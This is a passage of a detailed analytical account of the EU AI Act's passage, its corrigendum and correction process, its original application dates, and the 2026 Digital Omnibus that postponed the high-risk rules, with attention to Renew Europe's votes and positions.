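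AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin organisation that studies automated decision-making, argued against the compromise on the day of the vote. In *EU Parliament votes on AI Act*, Vieth-Ditlmann and Aszódi (2024) called the restrictions on facial recognition minimal and pointed out that they do not cover private companies or administrative authorities. Both remain subject to data protection law, but the Act's ban on live identification applies only to law enforcement. Vieth-Ditlmann and Aszódi also objected that police and migration authorities need not tell the public which high-risk systems they use. That makes it hard for outsiders to check whether the safeguards work.

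The Pirate Party's MEPs, who sat in the Greens/EFA group, went further and voted against the law. Patrick Breyer and Marcel Kolaja had supported the committee draft in May 2023, as Hahn had. In *Pirates*, a statement issued before the vote, Breyer argued that Parliament had set out to ban biometric mass surveillance and was "ending up legitimising it". He said governments could still, among other things, classify people by race, use video "lie detectors" and identify people from CCTV even for petty offences.

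He was right about petty offences, since Article 26 sets no minimum level of seriousness, and about lie detectors, which the Act treats as high-risk when police or border authorities use them. He overstated his point about race. Article 5 forbids systems that infer a person's race from biometric data, although it allows labelling and filtering of data that the police have acquired lawfully. Kolaja was more regretful. He was pleased with the rules he had negotiated for software that monitors students during online exams, but thought the Act's negatives outweighed its positives.

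Most MEPs who worried about surveillance voted for the Act. Melchior is the clearest example in Renew. She says on her website that Parliament closed loopholes in the Commission's proposal, so that governments and police "must have a mandate before using tracking" and cannot spy on everyone indiscriminately. "Closed" is too strong, because the Act exempts first identifications and allows late authorisation. Her yes was not simply loyalty to the group, since she had abstained on the Media Freedom Act a moment earlier.

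Most of the Pirates' group made a similar judgement. Greens/EFA (2024) welcomed the law as a historic step and said it had fought for robust safeguards. According to Table.Media, Benifei said Europe would ban unacceptable AI practices and protect the rights of workers and citizens thanks to Parliament.

A better argument for voting yes than either statement offers is that rejecting the Act would not have banned facial recognition. It would have left the police under existing data protection law and whatever their own governments allowed, at least until Parliament and the Council agreed on something else. The Act sets minimum restrictions, and member states can adopt stricter ones. AlgorithmWatch and 16 other organisations tried to use this option in *Offener Brief* (2024), an open letter to members of the German parliament that called for a national ban on biometric identification in public.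 The signatories included LOAD, an association for liberal digital policy. The German government, which included the FDP, had promised in its coalition agreement to rule out such surveillance.

Germany has since moved in the opposite direction. In summer 2025, the area around Frankfurt's main station became the first place in Germany with regular automated biometric identification. A Bundestag document describes this as a "Dammbruch" (the bursting of a dam). In spring 2026, AlgorithmWatch (2026) criticised plans to let investigators match the biometric data of suspects and witnesses against material on the internet. The plans would also let the asylum office do this with foreigners who have no valid passport.

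These powers come from German law, not the AI Act, and the Act's ban on building facial databases by indiscriminate scraping could yet limit the internet searches. Still, whether the Act ends mass surveillance, as Melchior hoped, depends heavily on national parliaments. The Digital Omnibus on AI has also postponed the high-risk rules, which include the conditions in Article 26.

### Were Renew's votes decisive?

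Renew's support was not needed for the AI Act to pass. At first reading, a law needs only more votes for than against, and abstentions do not count. Without the 80 Renew members who voted for it, the Act would still have passed by 443 votes to 46. Even if all 102 members of the group had attended and voted against it, it would have passed by 443 to 146.

Renew could not have defeated the Act with one large ally either, assuming everyone else voted as they did. If all the supporters in Renew and S&D had voted against it, the Act would still have passed by 314 to 255. If all those in Renew and the EPP had done so, it would have passed by 290 to 279. To defeat it, 239 supporters would have had to vote against it instead.

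That assumption is artificial. If Renew had turned against the deal in January, other groups and some governments would probably have reconsidered, and Renew's co-rapporteur would have been in an impossible position. The arithmetic shows only that Renew could not have blocked the Act by itself on the day of the vote.

Renew had more power in June 2023, when Parliament decided its own position on facial recognition. By March 2024 group sizes, the EPP and the two groups to its right held 305 seats, while S&D, Greens/EFA and The Left held 249. Renew's 102 members were enough to put the left-wing groups ahead. This is only a rough guide because groups rarely vote unanimously, but Renew was probably necessary to the majority that rejected the EPP's exceptions for live identification. Most of those exceptions came back in the December deal, and 80 of the 89 Renew members who voted in March accepted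 them as part of the full text.

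## From the corrected text to entry into force, and what became of the timetable

The text that MEPs approved on 13 March 2024 was not ready to become law. An EU regulation has equal force in all 24 official languages, and lawyer-linguists had not finished checking that the versions were legally sound and matched one another. *ToC of AI Act Final version* explains that the negotiators had rewritten so much of the Commission's proposal that legal experts had to review the text again for precision and consistency.

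According to a note by the Council of the EU (2024) on the March vote, the Council had to adopt the law in Parliament's exact wording to avoid a second reading. Parliament therefore had to correct the mistakes first, by replacing its own text.

### How Parliament corrected its text

It did so under Rule 241 of the rules of procedure then in force, which the European Parliament titled "Corrigenda". For a text that Parliament has agreed with other institutions, the procedure has five steps:

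1. The President of Parliament seeks those institutions' agreement to the corrections.
2. The President refers a draft corrigendum to the committee responsible.
3. The committee examines the draft and submits it to Parliament if it is satisfied that there is an error and that the draft corrects it properly.
4. Parliament announces the corrigendum at its next plenary session.
5. The corrigendum counts as approved unless a political group, or a minimum number of individual MEPs, asks for a vote within 24 hours.

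If Parliament votes a corrigendum down, it goes back to the committee, which can propose a different one or close the procedure.

Parliament published the AI Act's corrigendum on 16 April 2024. The European Parliament's *Ontwerpagenda* (2024), the Dutch version of the draft agenda, scheduled it for 9.00 to 9.15 at a joint meeting of IMCO and LIBE on 18 April. The plenary session of 22 to 25 April followed. No MEP objected, so the corrected text passed without a vote, according to Agence Europe's *Latest translated version of 'AI Act' approved by MEPs* (2024).

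Any political group could have forced a vote at that point, including The Left, most of whose members had opposed the law in March. But the vote would have been only on the corrections. Rejecting the corrections would have delayed the law and left Parliament's March position in place with its mistakes.

The corrections seem to have left the substance unchanged. DataGuidance's *Parliament publishes corrigendum on its position on AI Act* (2024) describes changes to language, numbering and references. Hogan Lovells' *Digital Transformation Notes* (2024) calls the corrigendum the result of a final check by lawyer-linguists.

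The definition of an AI system, on which much of the law's scope depends, gives an idea of how much the corrections changed. In March it began "a machine-based system designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy", as quoted in Wiggin's *EU AI Act formally adopted by European Parliament* (2024). The final version, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 12*, has "that is designed" instead of "designed" and an extra comma further on. Neither change affects which systems the law covers. One definition can't show how much the rest of a text of more than 400 pages changed, but Rule 241 allows only the correction of errors, and the governments would have had little reason to accept anything more.

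### The election deadline

The corrigendum came just in time for the April session, the last before the European elections in June 2024. MEPs used the session to finish pending work, adopting 96 acts in four days, 73 of them legislative, according to the Council of the EU's *Resolutions and Decisions adopted by the European Parliament* (2024).

The old Parliament had voted on many laws that the lawyer-linguists did not finish checking before the elections. The new Parliament had to approve the corrected texts, and Regulation Tomorrow (2024) reported that it approved twenty of them on 17 September 2024. One was the regulation on the cybersecurity of products with digital elements.

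If the AI Act had been among them, Parliament would have approved the corrected text almost five months later than it did. The Council could not have adopted the law before the autumn, and the first bans would probably have started to apply well into 2025. The new MEPs would not have had to vote on the law again, but one group could have insisted on a vote on the corrigendum.

### Later corrections to single languages

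The April corrigendum replaced Parliament's whole text before it became law. Since then, the EU has issued corrections to the published law, each fixing obvious errors in particular language versions. The Council's legal service circulates these corrections, the member states have eight days to comment, and Parliament receives a copy.

The Council of the EU's *Legislative acts and other instruments*, dated 17 September 2025, contains corrections to nine language versions. Most are small, such as removing a stray plural from the French and changing the Spanish word for "deepfake".

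One German mistake, of the kind lawyer-linguists are meant to catch, was more serious. The Act defines a biometric categorisation system as AI that assigns people to categories on the basis of their biometric data, unless this is a minor feature of another commercial service and strictly necessary for technical reasons. The German version omitted a "not", so a system met the definition only if it was such a minor feature. The ban on sorting people by race, religion or sexual orientation relies on this term and had applied since February 2025, so for more than seven months the German wording applied the ban to the systems the drafters had meant to exempt. The practical damage was probably slight, because EU courts interpret a law by comparing its language versions.

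The corrections continued in April 2026, when the Council of the EU's *Legislative acts and other instruments* (2026) covered the Spanish and Dutch versions. The Dutch version had two paragraphs numbered 11 in the article on reporting serious incidents. The Official Journal of the European Union published the Spanish correction, *Corrección de errores del Reglamento (UE) 2024/1689* (2026), on 4 May.

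### Entry into force and the original dates

The Council adopted the AI Act on 21 May 2024. According to datenrecht.ch (2024), a Swiss site on data law, the last changes concerned footnotes, capital letters in chapter headings and a few typos. The law is dated 13 June, the day it was signed, and the Official Journal published it on 12 July. It entered into force 20 days later, on 1 August 2024. Agence Europe had expected it to enter into force at the end of May.

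Most of the Act was to apply 24 months after it entered into force on 1 August 2024, with exceptions at six, 12 and 36 months. EurLexa's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024) lists the dates as 2 February 2025, 2 August 2025, 2 August 2026 (for most of the Act) and 2 August 2027, each the day after the relevant period ends.

The table compares the Act's original dates with those in force since the EU amended it in 2026. It follows *AI Act – Implementation timeline* (2026), by Tristan Marcelin of Parliament's research service.

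| Rules | Original date | Date since the 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| The eight original bans | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Fines for providers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Marking of synthetic content by systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| At least one regulatory sandbox in each member state | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
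| High-risk uses listed in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Ban on sexual deepfakes and AI-generated child abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

The first two stages began on time. The bans took effect in February 2025. The chapter on penalties and the duties of providers of general-purpose models, including duties on systemic risk, followed in August 2025. The Commission has been able to fine these providers since August 2026.

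Those providers still have no European standard to follow. Marcelin reports that the Commission had not requested one by October 2026. It points companies to the code of practice instead. Only a harmonised standard, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, gives a company a legal presumption that it complies. A developer that follows the code therefore has a good argument that it complies, but not that presumption.

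### Why the high-risk rules were late

The high-risk rules ran into trouble because the standards they depend on were late. The Act requires, for example, that a high-risk system be accurate and allow human oversight, and the standards are supposed to spell out what that means for an engineer. In May 2023 the Commission asked two European bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write them by April 2025. They missed that deadline and then a second one in August 2025.

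By then a campaign to "stop the clock" was under way. In July 2025, 43 associations asked the Commission not to delay or reopen the Act, according to Agence Europe's *EDRi, BEUC and over 40 associations urge European Commission not to simplify*. They wrote to three commissioners, including Séjourné, the former Renew group leader, who now held the industry portfolio. On 22 September a Commission official told MEPs that there would be no general pause (Kroet, 2025, *EU Commission rebuffs calls to press pause on AI Act*).

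The governments kept pushing for a regulatory pause. Denmark held the presidency of the Council at the time, and its digital minister, Caroline Stage Olsen, argued that companies lacked the standards and guidelines they needed. "If they can't comply, what's the point?" she asked in Agence Europe's *Danish Presidency of Council of EU still pushing for regulatory pause*.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules. According to Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025), its reasons were that member states had not put the law into practice and that companies needed time to adapt. The proposal would postpone the largest part of the law, but it was not strictly the general pause that the official had ruled out in September, because it left the bans and the duties for general-purpose models unchanged.

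The proposal became the Digital Omnibus on AI (Regulation (EU) 2026/1744). An omnibus is a single law that amends several others. Parliament and the Council had to finish it before 2 August 2026, when the high-risk rules would otherwise have begun to apply. They reached a deal on 7 May, which Parliament approved on 16 June and the Council on 29 June. The text provided for entry into force three days after publication, compared with 20 days for the AI Act.

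Tudorache assured MEPs in 2024 that the Act could cope with the speed of technological change. The Act's first major amendment resulted from delays by European standards bodies and governments rather than from new technology.

### What else the Omnibus changed

Besides moving dates, the law forbids AI that produces sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The European Commission lists the two together as a ninth banned practice. Lawmakers acted after a scandal over Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, according to Pisonero Hernández in *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*.

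EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes several other changes. Machinery no longer falls directly under the AI Act, though the Commission can add AI requirements to the EU's machinery rules. The Commission can also exempt products such as medical devices and toys from parts of the Act where other EU law already contains similar requirements. The AI Office gains clearer powers over AI systems whose provider also built the underlying general-purpose model, with exceptions for areas such as law enforcement and finance.

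The rules on systemic risk, including the compute threshold, did not change. CCIA, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, had complained to Euronews that the proposal missed a chance to raise the "outdated" threshold.

### Renew's part in the Omnibus

Renew again supplied one of Parliament's two lead negotiators. Michael McNamara, an Irish MEP, became co-rapporteur for LIBE in January 2026, the post Tudorache had held for the original Act. His counterpart in IMCO was Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the EPP. McNamara already co-chaired Parliament's working group on the implementation of the AI Act, according to Agence Europe's *EPP and Renew Europe take over task of simplifying AI Act* (2026).

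McNamara (2026), in *Ireland's digital moment*, an article for The Parliament Magazine, wrote that he viewed omnibus files "with skepticism". In his view, they can erode protections under pressure from lobbyists and leave the law weaker rather than simpler. He also noted that nobody had assessed the impact of this one beforehand. He still defended the delay, because the standards were not going to be ready and industry "could not reasonably comply" without them. He was proudest of the omnibus's ban on "nudification" tools.

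McNamara said when the deal was struck in May that that ban was a key part of Parliament's negotiating mandate, so Renew can claim only some of the credit for it. The mandate had passed in March 2026 by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to the European Parliament.

Support was much lower in June, when the final law passed by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. Most of the abstentions came from groups to the right of the EPP. ECR had said it would abstain because the law did not go far enough in simplifying the rules. Parliament never voted on ECR's amendments, since MEPs again voted on a finished deal as a whole.

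The roll call is in HowTheyVote.eu's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). Renew now had 77 members, of whom 57 voted in favour, none voted against, 11 abstained and nine did not vote. Support among those who voted was 84%, compared with 90% for the AI Act itself. As in 2024, the group's votes were not needed, since the law would have passed by 366 to 57 without them. Abir Al-Sahlani, one of the two Renew members who had voted against the AI Act, voted for the Omnibus.

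The abstentions again followed a national pattern, this time a French one. Szczepanski (2026), in *AI Omnibus*, reported that most of Renew's French delegation and most of the French Socialists abstained. The French government had wanted to reopen more of the Act, so its allies in Renew may have thought the result did not go far enough, though this is a guess. The French Socialists presumably had other reasons.

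Renew was also divided over the purpose of the law. Pisonero Hernández reported that in the debate on 15 June, Renew was among the groups that thought the simplification did not go far enough. Two weeks later, the group's co-rapporteur expressed concern in print that such laws go too far. The group's position in the debate was closer to the one Hahn took in 2024.

Neither Hahn nor Tudorache seems to have commented publicly on the postponement. Hahn had earlier warned that the Act's bureaucracy would burden small companies most, which is an argument for more time. But the sandboxes she counted among her successes are now due a year later, and the conditions for police searches of recorded footage, which she had thought too weak, will not apply until December 2027.

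### Was the delay justified?

The factual case for the delay is strong. When the original deadline arrived in August 2026, no harmonised standard for high-risk systems was available. The first, on quality management, appeared in October, while the rest were still in development. DIGITALEUROPE (2026), a trade association for the technology industry, had called the delay urgent because the standards were not ready. It also asked lawmakers to secure the delay first and take their time over the wider reform, but they put both in one law.

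The legal case is weaker than McNamara made it sound. Caroli, in *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus*, points out that the standards are voluntary and companies can show compliance in other ways. She argues that the Act cannot do without a working enforcement authority in each member state, and many governments had not finished setting theirs up. On this view, the governments gained extra time partly because of their own delay.

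Without a standard, a large company can pay lawyers and engineers to work out what "accurate" means, but most start-ups can't. Applying the rules on time would have been lawful, but hardest on the small companies that Renew said it wanted to protect. With too few authorities in place, it might also have done little for the public.

Vera Lúcia Raposo, a legal scholar, doubts that the extra time granted by the Omnibus will resolve the uncertainty. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), she argues that the Act's problems lie in its design. The same standards are meant to serve healthcare, policing and education, so they may be too general to be useful in any of them. There are also too few bodies qualified to assess products under several EU laws at once.

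The missed deadlines support her argument, although the standard published in October suggests the extra time is not entirely wasted. Her objection to the compute threshold is less convincing. She says only a few frontier developers can tell with confidence whether a model crosses it, but those are largely the companies the threshold is meant to cover.

The delay also disadvantages the people whom high-risk systems assess. One critic quoted by Euronews warned that a biased model could deny someone a loan without their knowledge. Data protection and discrimination law still apply here, but the Act's requirements on testing, documentation and human oversight do not apply yet. The Greens/EFA and The Left told Parliament that the EU had "yielded to blackmail" by reopening the Act. Most Greens still voted for the Omnibus, perhaps because of the new ban, which both groups welcomed.

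The delay's effects may outlast 2027. Under Article 111, high-risk systems put on the market before the rules apply fall under the Act only if their design later changes significantly. Soares (2026), in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, warned that postponing the rules without changing this principle could leave some sensitive systems permanently outside the law. For instance, a bank that buys credit-scoring software in early 2027 might never have to make it comply if nobody redesigns it.

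The gap is narrower for public authorities, because the 2024 text requires high-risk systems intended for their use to comply by August 2030, however old they are. Private companies have no such deadline for older systems, so they have an incentive to put systems on the market before December 2027 and to change them as little as possible afterwards.
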